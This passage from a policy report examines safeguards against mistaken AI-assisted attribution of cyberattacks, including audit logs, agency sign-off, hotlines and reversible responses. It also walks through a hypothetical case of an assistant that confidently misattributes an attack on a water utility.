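An audit record preserves the model version, instructions, evidence, searches and later edits. It mainly helps people find and correct an error afterwards. Zhu and Pu found that with complete records, four of their five models traced a fault to the right step in 85% to 97% of cases. When they removed what the agent had decided at each step, no model found the right step in any case. A log that shows only that a search ran and an answer came back would therefore be of little help. Full records take up storage, and access to them needs limits because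 they may expose passwords or secret sources.

Sign-off by several agencies can catch an error if one of them has separate evidence, and it can show where they disagree. In January 2017, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Russia's president wanted to help Donald Trump win the US election, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence, and the published assessment gave both ratings. But agencies that agree may all be relying on the same source. Before the 2003 Iraq war, US agencies accepted claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories that came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball. Each agency should therefore state what new evidence it contributed, not just that it agrees.

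### Norms, hotlines and reversible responses

In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a norm that states should consider all relevant information before blaming anyone for a cyber incident. That information includes the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the incident's consequences. The norm should make a government slower to act on a single AI finding. But it sets no standard of proof, and no court enforces it. Considering context can even contribute to an error, if ministers add the border crisis to an estimate that already includes it.

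Hotlines let governments ask questions and pass warnings before they act. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear risk centres for messages about cyber incidents and to set up a direct telephone line. The Obama administration used the risk centres in 2016 to warn Russia about election interference. Since 2024, the UN has run a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents.

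A hotline does little to identify the attacker. State B would probably deny the attack whether or not it was guilty, so its denial is almost useless as evidence. Server records that state A could verify would be more informative. The call is most useful for explaining that a military movement is defensive, or for agreeing to wait a day. It has few drawbacks, although it may prompt the attacker to destroy evidence.

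Reversible responses limit the harm from errors that earlier checks missed. State A can block addresses, isolate the pumps and raise its alert level without knowing who attacked. It can lift sanctions if the attribution turns out to be wrong, though some of the economic damage will remain. It cannot undo a fatal air strike, which is one reason a strike needs more certainty. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures should also, as far as possible, allow the state taking them to resume the obligations it suspended. However, a guilty state may suffer less or attack again if the response is restrained.

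The table separates binding rules from voluntary ones.

| Rule or procedure | Status in late 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US directive on analytic standards | Binding on US intelligence agencies | Does not bind companies or other states |
| Law on countermeasures | Binding on states as customary international law | States dispute details, and enforcement is weak |
| EU AI Act, labels on published AI text | Binding | Covers only some text, with an exception after human review |
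| EU AI Act, automatic logs for high-risk systems | Adopted, but not yet applicable | The whole act exempts systems used only for national security |
| NIST incident response guide | Voluntary guidance for companies | No penalty for ignoring it |
| UN norm on attribution | Voluntary | No standard of proof |
| UN directory of contacts | Voluntary | Contacts need not share evidence |
| Unit 42's framework | The company's own procedure | Other investigators need not use it |

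### The water utility again

Suppose group Y attacked the utility with a tool that group X also uses. By midnight, the assistant has found the tool, a blog post linking it to X, and two articles repeating the post. It answers "group X, linked to state B, 90% confident".

The first checks would not stop the attribution to X. The fingerprint is real, the citations lead to real pages, and the assistant names X in all ten repeated runs. A second model, given the same blog post, also names X. Recalibration can't help, because the utility has never confirmed an attribution. Allowing the assistant to answer "unknown" might help, but the file is full of details that appear to support an answer, and most models in Zhu and Pu's test failed to decline in that situation.

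A strict evidence link would catch the claim "linked to state B" if the assistant had supplied it from memory. Tracing both articles back to the blog post would also show that the three sources were really one. The most promising check on the first night is the analyst's own estimate, made before opening the assistant's report. That estimate would have been 46%, and a list of competing hypotheses would have kept Y under consideration.

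If nobody did this, the finding would reach the intelligence agencies. An agency with intercepted messages from Y could stop it there, but an agency without any might approve it and make the mistaken finding look better supported. Source scores and a precise AI label would give ministers a reason to ask what the second agency had added. A denial from state B over the hotline would not settle whether the finding was correct.

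The result would be worse if Y had planted the tool to frame X. Tracing the articles would still reduce three sources to one, and the analyst's lower figure would still be a reason for caution, but neither would expose the forgery. That would require a second technical analysis, which might take weeks. If state A had only isolated the pumps and imposed sanctions by then, it could lift the sanctions and apologise, but if it had bombed a base in state B, the two states would already be at war when the corrected report arrived.
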